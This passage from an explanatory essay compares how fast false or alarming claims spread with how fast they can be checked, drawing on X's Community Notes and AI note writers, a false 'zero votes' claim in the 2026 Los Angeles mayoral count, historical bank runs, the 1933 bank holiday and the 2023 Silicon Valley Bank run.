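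Late exposure also achieved little in the growth model, because by then real recruits had replaced the fakes and kept the cascade going. On X, a late note does little because most of the post's spread is already over, and the people who saw it early have moved on without seeing the note. Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that people who engage with a post will get a message if it later receives a note. That could reach some of the early audience, but only for the minority of posts that get a note.

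The notes were less effective in some of the places where allegiance is most at stake. They reduced later reposts by 58% for political posts and 64% for others, and by 56% for accounts with many followers and 69% for accounts with few. These are still large reductions. The much bigger problem for political notes is how often they fail to appear at all.

Notes also lead people to delete their posts, which is the closest thing in these data to a reversed switch. Renault and colleagues found that users had deleted 15.8% of tweets whose notes scored just above the threshold and 8.6% of those whose notes scored just below it. Neither team could follow the spread of deleted posts, so both probably underestimate the effect of notes.

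The earlier study by Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no evidence that launching Community Notes, first in the United States and then worldwide, had reduced engagement with misleading tweets. This may not contradict the findings above, because the study measured the program's effect on misleading tweets in general, most of which never displayed a note. If notes appear on 15% of such posts and prevent 15% of the spread of each, they prevent about 2% of the total spread, which would be easy to miss. The effect was probably even smaller at launch, because a visible note reduced later reposts by only about 25% in the program's first month, compared with 70% by the twenty-first.

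### What AI writers speed up

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. An AI writer can read more posts than any volunteer and draft a correction much faster. Human contributors still rate every note, so the AI cannot publish one on its own.

The R Street Institute found 24 active AI writers in its first seven months of data, and they had produced 31,464 notes. The median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for their notes and 6.3 hours for notes by people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Similar times are to be expected, since the same volunteers rate both. Verdicts got faster for both kinds of writer, from a median of about 7.5 hours at the start of the period to about 5 hours in early 2026.

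X's own team reports a gain in speed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which writes notes using versions of Grok, the AI model built into X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

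The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues measured who submits a note first, while R Street measured how long raters take after a note is submitted. An AI writer could cut hours from the first stage without changing the second. Neither figure covers the entire wait from post to visible note. Miller and colleagues say that earlier proposals lead to earlier display, and that the Community Writer's notes get 55% of all views of visible notes, slightly more than their share of those notes. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the Community Writer picked more popular posts. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which built the Community Writer, and they mention an outside study whose AI writer was slower than people.

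The fast stage still takes time because AI writers depend on people to notice a post. X supplies them with lists of posts that users have questioned. The shortest list requires several explicit requests for a note, and the median post on it is already ten hours old. A post can enter the longest list after a single user asks Grok whether it is true. The median age there is about three hours, although a tenth of the posts arrive within nine minutes. Adding five hours for a verdict brings the total to about eight hours, down from 15, but that is still after half of a typical post's reposts have happened.

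More AI notes could also slow the raters down. According to DDIA, the share of English-language notes that nobody had rated rose from 8% for 2024 to 17% in early 2025, before the AI writers arrived. So far the AI writers seem to use raters' time well, needing about 304 ratings for each note that became visible, compared with 908 for human writers. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

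The clearest benefit of AI writers may be that more posts get a correction. In the R Street data, 18.0% of AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9% of notes by people, and the gap was wider on political topics, at 15.8% to 5.7%. Miller and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI writers had helped raise the daily number of visible notes by 86%. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had only AI-written proposals. Some of these posts would otherwise have had no correction, so even a late note was an improvement.

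A more elaborate use of AI has worked less well. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest changes. The drafts improve with revision, but each accepted revision counts as a new note that needs new ratings, and only about 41% of the people who rated the first version rate the second. De and colleagues found that just 1.8% of collaborative notes became visible, and that they took longer than other notes to receive a verdict. Most collaborative notes were on posts with no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

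### Zero votes in Los Angeles

Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election on June 2, 2026. The leading candidates were Mayor Karen Bass and City Councilmember Nithya Raman, both Democrats, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star. The top two would advance to a November runoff. In the county's first results, released at 8:15 that evening, Bass had 117,579 votes, Pratt had 86,323 and Raman had 61,949.

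At about 8:35 the county added another 48,433 votes. Many news websites take their results from the Associated Press (AP), whose automated system first copied the new totals for a group of candidates that included Bass and Raman, then copied those for the group that included Pratt one minute later. For that minute, the websites showed about 24,800 new votes and none for Pratt. In fact he had received 21,870 of the new votes, to 12,850 for Bass and 9,521 for Raman.

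People watching the count closely had already taken screenshots. Over the next few days, users on X claimed that Pratt had "got 0 out of 24,000 votes" in a late-night batch. Some calculated, correctly, that this was practically impossible for a candidate in second place, and concluded that it proved fraud. The calculation was equally good evidence that the display was wrong. Musk wrote that "they" were no longer even trying to hide the fraud, and a member of Congress repeated the claim.

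A true count existed the whole time. McCullough's *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (2026), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, established that the county had never published a batch without votes for Pratt and that at least two independent election trackers had reported the update correctly that night. The news websites showed correct totals again after a minute, but the public still needed an explanation of how the lag had produced the screenshot. The Los Angeles Times' *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about L.A. vote count* (2026) provided one on June 5, nearly three days after the lag, with statements from the AP and the county. PolitiFact's ruling followed on June 8.

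Late on June 5, Bill Essayli, a Trump appointee who leads the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, also denied the claim. Its believers had some reason to trust him. He wrote that his office had reviewed the county's records and that every candidate had received votes in every update. But *DOJ debunks social media claim of discrepancy in LA mayor vote count* (Iyer, 2026) reports that earlier the same day he had said there was evidence of election fraud in California and that investigations were under way.

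AI systems did not shorten the delay, and at first they added to the confusion. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) reconstructs what happened on X. Grok's early answers described the result as anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. Some contributors then proposed notes that cited Grok as proof. A draft collaborative note on the original viral post cited NBC News and Wikipedia to support the claim that the results showed a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. The screenshot was genuine, but the draft's sources showed only that websites had displayed the figures, not whether the county had counted votes that way.

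Both errors probably occurred because an AI system that searches the web in the first hours after an event finds mostly the rumour and repetitions of it. Grok's answers improved once corrections had been published, and the collaborative note became accurate too. Such a system can spread the result of a check faster after somebody has made one, but here it could not replace the phone call to the AP.

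By June 10, contributors had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, with links to the county's results and other records. None of the 60 had become visible to the public. The notes had plenty of ratings, but raters with different viewpoints did not agree on them.

DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can act as a veto on a basic fact. The ratings don't show why people disagreed, and some raters may have disliked the wording of a note or thought it unnecessary. But the pattern is not unique to Los Angeles. When de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes around the 2024 US elections, they judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, and only two of those had appeared. Community Notes works well on scams and miracle cures, which no political party has an interest in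 defending, but in a dispute over which side has more support, one side always has a reason to reject the answer.

The rumour also differed from a fabricated consensus in that it was an allegation that the official count was fake, not an invention of supporters for Pratt. The losing side can make this accusation against any true count, and it is easier to sustain when the count is slow. California took days to process its ballots, and Trump cited the wait as evidence of cheating. As officials counted more votes, Raman overtook Pratt and went through to the final round with Bass. Experts attributed this to the city's Democratic majority, but someone who had seen the screenshot could think the fraud had succeeded.

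By then a different story had begun to spread, that somebody had used homeless people's ballots to rig the election. Videos on TikTok showed people on Skid Row, a district of Los Angeles where many homeless people live, who said they had taken a few dollars to vote for Bass. The county replied that one of them was registered in another city. *Unfounded claims of homeless voter fraud roil L.A* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported interviews with 20 residents of the area, none of whom had received such an offer. This claim was harder to refute than the first because no public record could quickly settle it.

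## Bank runs started by false rumours, and the bank holiday of 1933

A bank facing a rumour can close its doors to stop withdrawals while somebody examines its books. Nobody had a similar way to stop people from sharing the Los Angeles screenshot while fact-checkers worked out what had happened. American banks closed for this purpose hundreds of times before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and in March 1933 the president closed every bank in the country at once.

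In a bank run, many depositors suddenly demand their money, and each withdrawal gives the others more reason to withdraw. The fact depositors need to check is whether the bank's assets cover what it owes, rather than a number of supporters, and an accurate count of the people queueing outside would not tell them.

### Why people run on a sound bank

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described bank runs as a coordination problem. A bank lends out most of the money people deposit and cannot call the loans back on demand. If only a few depositors want cash, the bank pays them and everyone's money is safe. If they all want cash at once, the bank has to close, its loans lose value, and the people at the back of the queue bear the loss. So a depositor who expects the others to run should run too, even if the bank would have been fine otherwise.

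Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, put the argument into a small model. A bank owes its depositors D, holds cash C and has made loans L. The loans will pay back θ for each dollar lent, including interest. If the bank fails, the process of winding it up destroys a share ρ of the loans' value. Then:

- the bank is insolvent if θ < (D − C) / L
- a run can destroy it if θ < (D − C) / [(1 − ρ)L]

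Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, cash of 20 and loans of 90, and failure would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. The bank is insolvent only if its loans pay back less than 89 cents on the dollar, but a run can destroy it if they pay back less than $1.11. If they pay back exactly a dollar, the bank has 110 to cover deposits of 100. But in a run, the first depositors to withdraw take the 20 in cash, and the rest share the 72 left from the loans, which is 90 cents on the dollar. A depositor who believed a false rumour that everybody was withdrawing would therefore have good reason to withdraw too.

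The economist Gary Gorton and others have developed the rival view that depositors run because they cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones. Depositors therefore react to public signs of trouble, such as a falling stock market or a queue at the bank across the street. They may mistake people who merely need cash for people who know of a problem.

The two reasons for following a crowd, coordination and information, lead to different predictions about bank runs. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run destroys the bank, because depositors who expected it to survive would not have run. If depositors are merely confused, a sound bank can survive a run, provided it can show that it is sound.

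Correia and colleagues add one such way to their model. A bank that runs out of cash can close temporarily and pay a share τ of its loans' value for an examination that certifies it as solvent. The bank then survives if θ is above (D − C) / [(1 − τ)L]. If τ is 5% in the example above, the loans need to pay back only 94 cents on the dollar instead of $1.11. Depositors who know about this option also have less reason to run.

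### Fifty-three false alarms

Testing these predictions requires a list of runs that includes the ones banks survived, but official records list only the failures. Correia and colleagues therefore searched historical newspapers. They used keywords and a cheap language model to narrow 372 million articles to about 801,000, then a better model to extract the banks, dates and events. They gave all the articles about each episode to three models and settled what had happened by a vote among the models' outputs. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks from 1863 to 1934. Eight students also searched by hand for a month, and the database included 94% of the runs they found on national (federally chartered) banks. Coverage is probably worse for small banks, especially for runs that had no serious consequences.

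More than half of the runs, 2,074, ended without the bank failing. Among national banks, whose balance sheets are available, a run raised the chance of failure that year by 38 percentage points, from a normal level of less than 1%.

Newspapers traced 53 runs on national banks to a specific piece of misinformation or confusion and said that it was false. In Los Angeles in 1910, a large crowd gathered at the Merchants National Bank because a famous boxer was depositing his money there. Other people took the crowd for a run and started a real one. The First National Bank of Minneapolis had a run after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that it had stopped paying depositors.

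False alarms like these were much less dangerous than other runs. In the table, strength means how safe a bank looked on its latest published balance sheet.

| Kind of run | Increase in the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| All runs | 38 points |
| All runs, weakest tenth of banks | 59 points |
| All runs, strongest tenth of banks | about 10 points |
| False rumour or confusion | 11 points |
| False rumour or confusion, strongest third of banks | about 0 |
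| Other runs, strongest third of banks | 12 points |

This is evidence against a strong form of Diamond and Dybvig's argument, in which fear alone can destroy a healthy bank. It fits the confusion view better. So does the finding that runs were 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure when they coincided with a run on another bank in the same city, presumably because nervous depositors were running on healthy banks.

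The figure of zero is uncertain, because the estimates imply that only about a dozen of the 53 false alarms hit strong banks. Even if the true risk of failure were one in ten, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no failures in a dozen such runs. The way cases were selected may also make the figure too low. A run counts as a false alarm only if a newspaper said the rumour was false, and editors have less reason to say so once the bank has failed. If a rumour ruined a sound bank and no newspaper corrected it, the run would not be counted as a false alarm.

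Depositors could sometimes have told for themselves which banks were likely to fail. When one bank that would fail within a year is compared with one that would not, a simple score based on published balance sheets identifies the failing bank about 87% of the time. Yet people ran on both kinds. Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors often pay no attention until striking news alarms them, so publishing accurate figures in advance did not prevent false alarms.

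### Closing the doors to look at the books

The newspaper reports often give exact dates, so we can compare the speed of a run with the speed of a check on the bank's finances. In nearly 40% of runs on national banks, the bank suspended payments the same day, and more than half of runs led to a suspension, mostly within a few days. Failures accumulated over about a month and reached about 35% of runs after 40 days. Banks that stopped paying usually did so within hours, but it could take weeks to learn whether a bank would fail. Banks had those hours because depositors had to queue in person, which they no longer need to do.

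In the growth model from the first section, a suspension sets the rate of joining to zero, so the run doesn't grow however long the check takes, although depositors have to manage without their money in the meantime. Suspension works for the same reason in the model with an examination, where the bank closes before withdrawals force it to give up its loans at a loss.

Suspension alone does not reassure depositors. In 2,549 of the runs the bank closed at some point, and it reopened in only 639 of those, so depositors who found the doors shut had good reason to worry. An examination by state or federal officials, or by the local clearinghouse (an association of a city's banks), could reassure them. A clearinghouse regularly inspected its members and could lend to them in a run, so it knew the bank and stood to lose money if it judged wrongly. National banks in cities with a clearinghouse were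 more likely to survive a run.

Newspapers mention examinations more often in runs that ended in failure than in runs that did not, but this isn't evidence that examinations did harm, because examiners closed banks they found insolvent. In January 1924, several newspapers blamed a "false rumor" for a heavy run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. The bank suspended, and federal officials rated all its assets as doubtful. Depositors recovered only 29% of their money, so even if the rumour was false, those who believed it were right to withdraw.

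Many banks avoided suspension by paying everyone who asked, and in 1,435 of the runs the bank never closed. Surviving banks often made a show of strength, such as having a truckload of cash delivered in full view of the queue. Watching a bank pay is the fastest check available, and anyone can do it, but it only proves that the bank has cash today.

Leaving a bank was also fairly easy to undo. At banks that survived a false alarm, deposits fell by about 5% of the bank's assets and recovered within two years, although lending stayed lower for longer. Deposits in the city as a whole hardly changed, because people moved their money to other local banks. After runs that led to a suspension and a reopening, deposits stayed down by about 15% of assets for at least five years. Those runs were probably more severe to begin with, but a suspension may also drive depositors away for good. A bank can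 no longer recover once it fails, because a receiver then breaks it up.

### March 1933

By early 1933, people were losing confidence in banks generally. The crisis reached a critical point in Detroit, where the Union Guardian Trust Company needed a government loan. Its largest depositor, Henry Ford, refused a concession the loan depended on and also threatened to withdraw his money from another big Detroit bank. On February 14 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state.

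Francis Awalt, who supervised national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency, says in his memoir, *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969), that he opposed the Michigan closure because he was sure it would spread. It did spread, as Silber explains in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), because the closure confirmed people's fear that banks were unsafe, and depositors in other states rushed to withdraw cash while they could. A suspension that covers only some of the people who might leave can make the others leave faster.

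On Thursday, March 2, President Herbert Hoover was willing to close all the country's banks only if Franklin Roosevelt, who would succeed him on Saturday, agreed to call Congress into session. Roosevelt would not commit himself before taking office. The next day, while their advisers were still negotiating, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Its reserves were already below the legal minimum.

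Federal officials spent that night persuading state governors to close the banks instead. The governor of Pennsylvania was staying in Washington and did not answer his telephone or his door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him. By Saturday, March 4, most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals.

That morning Awalt met with the outgoing Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, and a few others to plan the reopening. They divided the banks into three classes. Class A banks had enough liquid assets to open at once and meet all demands. Class B banks needed support first, and Class C banks would stay shut unless somebody could reorganize them. Awalt estimated that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks belonged in Class A, an estimate that turned out to be about 400 too low.

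At 1 a.m. on Monday, March 6, Roosevelt ordered every bank to stop all business, so nobody could withdraw, deposit or transfer money. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* quotes newspaper reports that people took the closure with good humour and that their main difficulty was cashing paychecks. Many shops extended credit.

Early on Wednesday, March 8, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked each for a sorted list of the national banks in his district by 6 p.m. As the lists came in, an assistant marked the banks with coloured pins on a map of the United States. The map showed that the liquid banks were fairly evenly spread but too few to keep the country running.

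Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on Thursday, March 9. It could act quickly partly because Awalt already had drafts of two main parts of the Act locked in his office. The Act let the Federal Reserve issue new currency backed by a bank's ordinary assets rather than gold, and let a government lender buy shares in banks that needed capital. When senators asked how many national banks could open, Awalt said about 2,600 without the Act and 5,300 with it.

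Roosevelt then extended the closure for a few days so that officials could license individual banks. The Treasury wanted the regional Reserve Banks to recommend each member bank that reopened. Awalt reasoned that a Reserve Bank would then have to lend any bank it had recommended whatever that bank needed. The Federal Reserve Board resisted for the same reason but eventually gave way. The hardest case was the Bank of America in California, with deposits of over $600 million. An examiner had warned in 1932 that it would be in jeopardy unless conditions and management changed. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco opposed its reopening for about eight hours, until 2 a.m. Washington time.

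On Sunday evening, March 12, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio and said that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Because the broadcast was national, listeners also knew that other depositors had heard the same promise. Banks began to open on Monday in the twelve Federal Reserve cities, on Tuesday in other cities with clearinghouses, and from Wednesday elsewhere. This order gave people in smaller places a day or two to see whether depositors in the big cities ran. Those depositors instead queued to pay their money back in, and by Wednesday banks with 90% of the country's banking resources were open.

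Silber uses weekly figures for currency in circulation to trace the run and its reversal:

| Date in 1933 | Currency held by the public | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | $5.56 billion | +$0.09 billion |
| February 22 | $5.70 billion | +$0.14 billion |
| March 1 | $6.43 billion | +$0.73 billion |
| March 8 | $7.25 billion | +$0.82 billion |
| March 15 | $6.98 billion | −$0.27 billion |
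| March 22 | $6.32 billion | −$0.66 billion |
| March 29 | $6.07 billion | −$0.25 billion |

People had taken out $1.78 billion in the four weeks to March 8, and they returned two thirds of it in the next three.

### A guarantee or a review

Silber doubts that the review could have reassured anyone who understood banking, because officials could not possibly have inspected so many banks properly in a week. In his view, people trusted the reopened banks because the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in them. The Act let the Federal Reserve supply unlimited currency to any bank that opened. On March 11, Roosevelt promised the Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on such loans. The directors of the New York Reserve Bank had already noted that they were becoming guarantors of the deposits in practice, and the New York Times was reporting much the same interpretation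 by the time the banks reopened.

Silber has strong evidence of what officials and bankers believed, but weaker evidence about ordinary depositors. He acknowledges that most Americans did not read the New York Times and that the public knew nothing of the promise to cover losses. He suggests that the promise convinced bankers and the press, whose confidence then spread, while Roosevelt's manner on the radio persuaded many others.

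Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, give the review much more of the credit. Federal supervisors had identified troubled banks throughout the crisis of the 1930s but lacked the power to close them until Roosevelt gave it to them. On this account, his claim that the reopened banks were sound was credible because other banks had stayed shut. If the government had reopened every bank, depositors could not have used a license to tell a sound bank from a troubled one.

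Awalt's figures suggest that the guarantee was a large part of why the bank holiday succeeded. He gave the Senate two counts of the banks fit to open, 2,600 and 5,300, and the banks' books were the same for both. The extra 2,700 became fit to open because the Act would supply them with cash and capital. But the guarantee also depended on the review. Without a list of banks to exclude, the Federal Reserve would have been lending freely to insolvent banks, and its officials were already reluctant. Both measures took effect in the same week, so the return of cash does not show how much each contributed.

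In earlier runs, hundreds of banks had suspended payments and reopened without any government guarantee, so a pause and a check, sometimes with loans from neighbouring banks, could be enough for a single bank to reopen. But those banks typically remained smaller for years, whereas in 1933 most of the missing cash was back within weeks. This suggests that the guarantee helped bring it back. The comparison is rough, though, because depositors who left one bank in an ordinary run could choose another, while in 1933 the main alternative was to keep cash at home.

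Fear of punishment may also have played a part. Emergency rules required banks to refuse any withdrawal they believed was for hoarding, so the lack of withdrawals after the reopening is weak evidence of trust. The return of cash is better evidence, but people were under some pressure to return it. Conti-Brown and Vanatta cite newspaper reports from March 9 and 10, before any bank had reopened, that the government would identify people who hoarded gold and that frightened hoarders had turned in $30 million.

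The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore give the bank holiday little credit for the economic turnaround. They attribute the rise in share prices that spring to Roosevelt's willingness to let the dollar fall and prices rise, which became clear only later. Silber replies that the Dow Jones index rose by 15% on March 15, the first day of trading after the closure. A rise that large is hard to dismiss, but why the economy recovered and why the run ended are separate questions, and a falling dollar does not obviously explain why people redeposited their money.

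If Silber is right, depositors did not need the check on their bank to be accurate, because they would not lose money if it was wrong. Such a guarantee removes the fear that other depositors will withdraw, which drives runs in Diamond and Dybvig's model. It has no obvious counterpart in a revolt, since nobody can credibly promise to compensate supporters of the losing side.

### How much officials could check in a week

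The check was quick because it relied mostly on earlier examinations. Examiners visited most national banks twice a year, so when Awalt asked for lists within a day, they were sorting banks they already knew. But the crisis had changed the value of the banks' assets since the last visit, and Awalt admits that he could not be sure of every bank's condition. He had no reliable information about state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The Treasury left those to the state authorities, which many officials thought was a mistake.

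Wigmore wrote that there were no standards for deciding which banks should reopen after the bank holiday. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought the panic might have resumed if people had realized that nobody could separate sound banks from unsound ones in a few days.

Awalt shared some of this doubt at the time. When Roosevelt read him a draft of the radio address on March 11, Awalt pointed out that in the hurry there might be exceptions to the promise to open only sound banks. Roosevelt replied sharply that they would open only sound banks. In practice, officials licensed banks that were not insolvent and had assets to borrow against, and expected to supply the missing capital later. Some banks were therefore sound only if depositors stayed and the government supplied the capital, and the public statement that they were sound helped make both happen.

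Banks that were wrongly kept closed are harder to trace. When the first round of licensing ended on April 12, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed, and according to Jabaily about 4,000 never reopened. Supervisors had good grounds to close many of them, but sorting banks by telegram in a day probably also shut some that a longer examination would have saved.

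## The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

The depositors who ran on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 had good reason to be afraid. The bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its large bond portfolio had lost value as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement and said that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

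The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how fast a cascade can move when the people in it know each other and can withdraw their money by wire transfer. It began with a true announcement, so it can't show what a fabricated claim would do.

The losses were real, but their size depended partly on the depositors. A safe bond pays in full at maturity but sells for less before then if interest rates have risen. The more depositors left, the more bonds SVB would have to sell at a loss, which gave the remaining depositors a reason to run, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

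### From Wednesday to Sunday

On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss and planned to raise new capital. Fortune (2023) puts the amount it needed at $2.25 billion. Earlier that day Silvergate, a bank popular with cryptocurrency firms, had announced that it was shutting down.

Axios' *Timeline* (2023) records that SVB's shares fell 30% when the market opened on Thursday and 60% by the end of the day. Venture capital funds and start-ups began to pull out their money, and the chief executive, Greg Becker, failed to calm them in a conference call. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion that day, according to a regulatory filing quoted in Weinstein's *$42 billion in one day* (2023).

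On Friday morning the bank told the Federal Reserve to expect far larger withdrawals than the day before. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, later said that another $100 billion "was scheduled to go out the door that day" (quoted in Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*). Requests over the two days totaled 81% of the deposits SVB held at the end of 2022. California's banking regulator closed the bank before Friday's withdrawals could go out. In a notice quoted in Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the regulator called the bank insolvent because the withdrawals had left it unable to pay its obligations as they came due.

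The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, took over SVB. It promised insured depositors their money by Monday morning. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, and those depositors would get part of their money in advance and the rest as the FDIC sold the bank's assets. On Sunday, March 12, the government guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that had failed over the weekend. The Federal Reserve also created a program to lend to other banks for up to a year.

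If 25% of deposits had left or were leaving at one point and 87% were 24 hours later, the growth model from the first section implies that early withdrawals doubled about every five and a half hours. The true doubling time was probably shorter, because the second day's requests had already arrived by Friday morning. A Community Note on X typically takes about 15 hours to appear, long enough for early withdrawals to double nearly three times at the estimated rate.

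The guarantee did not bring SVB's depositors back. *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (Chu, Frazier and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FDIC, traced deposits at SVB, Signature and a third failed bank, First Republic. According to Banking Dive's report on the study, SVB lost half of the deposits it had held on March 6, mostly between March 9 and March 14. Only about a quarter of deposits left on Thursday, March 9, and the bank was shut on Friday. Much of the rest of the withdrawals therefore probably came after it reopened under the FDIC on Monday, when the government was already guaranteeing every dollar.

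Depositors in March 1933 returned most of their cash to the banks, but their main alternative was to keep it at home. A start-up in 2023 could wire its money to one of the country's largest banks, so it had little reason to leave its deposits in a bank that had just failed, even if they were guaranteed.

### Twenty billion dollars in the wrong place

SVB tried to borrow money on Thursday to survive the run, but it was too slow. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* describes the attempt. The bank first turned to the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of a group of regional institutions that lend to banks against collateral such as mortgages. These institutions raise the money by issuing debt, so they can generally lend only while the debt market is open. It was already midday in California, and SVB's request was too large to process that day.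 The Home Loan Bank offered a smaller loan, which SVB turned down.

SVB then asked the Home Loan Bank to move $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve, whose discount window makes emergency loans to banks. The Fed bases the size of these loans on the value of the collateral a bank has pledged to it, and SVB had pledged this collateral to the Home Loan Bank. Moving it required several procedural steps. Because SVB still had loans from the Home Loan Bank, the lender had to check that those loans would still be covered before it released the collateral. The check was sensible, and on an ordinary day a delay of some hours would have done SVB little harm.

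A faster transfer would probably not have saved the bank by itself. Twenty billion dollars was less than half of what customers asked for on Thursday and a fifth of what they had lined up for Friday. The money would have helped more earlier, when few customers were leaving and seeing them paid might have reassured others. SVB would have had to pledge the collateral to the Fed before Thursday to have the money ready by then.

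### Seven runs compared

SVB's run was extraordinarily fast even by the standards of other large modern runs. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), an essay by the economist Jonathan Rose, sets it beside six others:

| Bank | Run began | Share of deposits insured | Outflow | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
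| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 9, 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day, then the next |
| Signature | March 10, 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day, then the next |
| First Republic | March 10, 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

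Continental Illinois lost about 4% of its funding per business day. SVB lost funding six times as fast on the first day of its run and would have lost it even faster on the second.

Rose thinks the usual explanation, that people can now empty an account from a phone, accounts for only a small part of the difference, because most of the money in these runs belonged to large companies, which have been able to withdraw electronically since the late 1970s. Continental's customers could order transfers from their own computer terminals. During its run, the lobby stayed calm while withdrawal orders came into the wire room one after another. Even in the 1930s, large depositors moved money by wire without joining the queue outside.

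Phones and online banking helped households and small firms withdraw their money sooner, but Rose estimates the difference at several hours, or a day or two at most. Even if all of Continental's depositors had acted two days sooner, its run would still have lasted eight days.

He gives more weight to who the depositors were. Continental's depositors came from many industries and had no particular reason to act together. Many of SVB's shared venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to leave, and they talked to each other during the run. Signature and Silvergate had many cryptocurrency firms among their customers, and both banks ran networks that let these firms pay each other instantly. A firm on Silvergate's network could tell that others were leaving when they stopped trading with it.

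The same table contains some evidence against this explanation. First Republic's customers had the same phones as SVB's but apparently weren't connected through common investors in the same way, and they still withdrew about 14% of its deposits on the first day and 23% on the next business day. That is a larger share in two business days than Continental lost in ten days. However, when the run began, First Republic's depositors had just seen SVB fail, and most of its deposits were uninsured.

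The effects of depositors' connections and of technology are also hard to separate. SVB's depositors coordinated through smartphones and social media, and the same network of founders and investors might have moved more slowly by telephone. Seven runs are too few to determine how much each factor contributed, but it seems clear that smartphones alone cannot explain why SVB's run was so much faster than Continental's.

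The evidence is firmer that larger depositors were more likely to run. PCBB's *What the FDIC's New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026), which summarizes Chu and colleagues' study for community banks, reports that 74% of SVB's top half-percent of depositors had left by March 17, compared with 23% of the smallest fifth. Long-standing customers were slightly less likely to run, but this mattered much less than having a large uninsured balance. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

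Each depositor in the top group at SVB had at least $49 million there, and the group held 39% of all deposits, so it had at most about 1,400 members. Someone who wanted to start such a run with a false story would have had few people to convince, but those people would have had the means to check it.

### What Twitter added

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that social media sped up the run. It compares the volume of discussion about publicly traded banks with each bank's share price, using 5.4 million tweets posted from January 2020 to March 13, 2023.

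Their argument starts from a ratio that measures whether a bank could still cover its insured depositors during a run:

coverage = (assets − s × uninsured deposits − insured deposits) / insured deposits

Here s is the share of uninsured deposits that is withdrawn. Take a bank whose assets would sell for 90, with uninsured deposits of 90 and insured deposits of 10. If uninsured depositors withdraw half their money, 45 remains to cover the 10 of insured deposits. If they withdraw all of it, nothing remains. The ratio reaches zero when s is about 89%, because the remaining assets then equal the insured deposits. Cookson and colleagues propose that depositors at banks with a large Twitter following are more likely to leave together, which would make s higher for the same balance sheet.

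Their results fit this. Banks in the top third for Twitter discussion before the crisis lost about 6 percentage points more of their share value in the first half of March. Among banks with large bond losses and many uninsured deposits, shares fell by about 30% at those with the most Twitter activity and about 15% at those with little. The difference remained when the researchers left out SVB.

They also used the timing of tweets to look for a causal link. When a bank had been discussed heavily in the previous four hours, its shares tended to fall further, especially if its balance sheet was weak. Prices fell within minutes of negative tweets, and fell more if the writer appeared to belong to the start-up community. The first wave of tweets about SVB used its stock ticker, SIVB, and presumably came from investors. A much larger wave followed, using the bank's ordinary name, and probably included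 many tweets from depositors.

This makes it unlikely that people were only tweeting about price falls that had already happened. It does not rule out a common cause, such as a news report or a message in a private group chat that made people both tweet and sell. Nobody assigned tweets to banks at random, the way Muchnik and colleagues assigned votes to comments, and banks with many Twitter followers may also have more closely connected customers.

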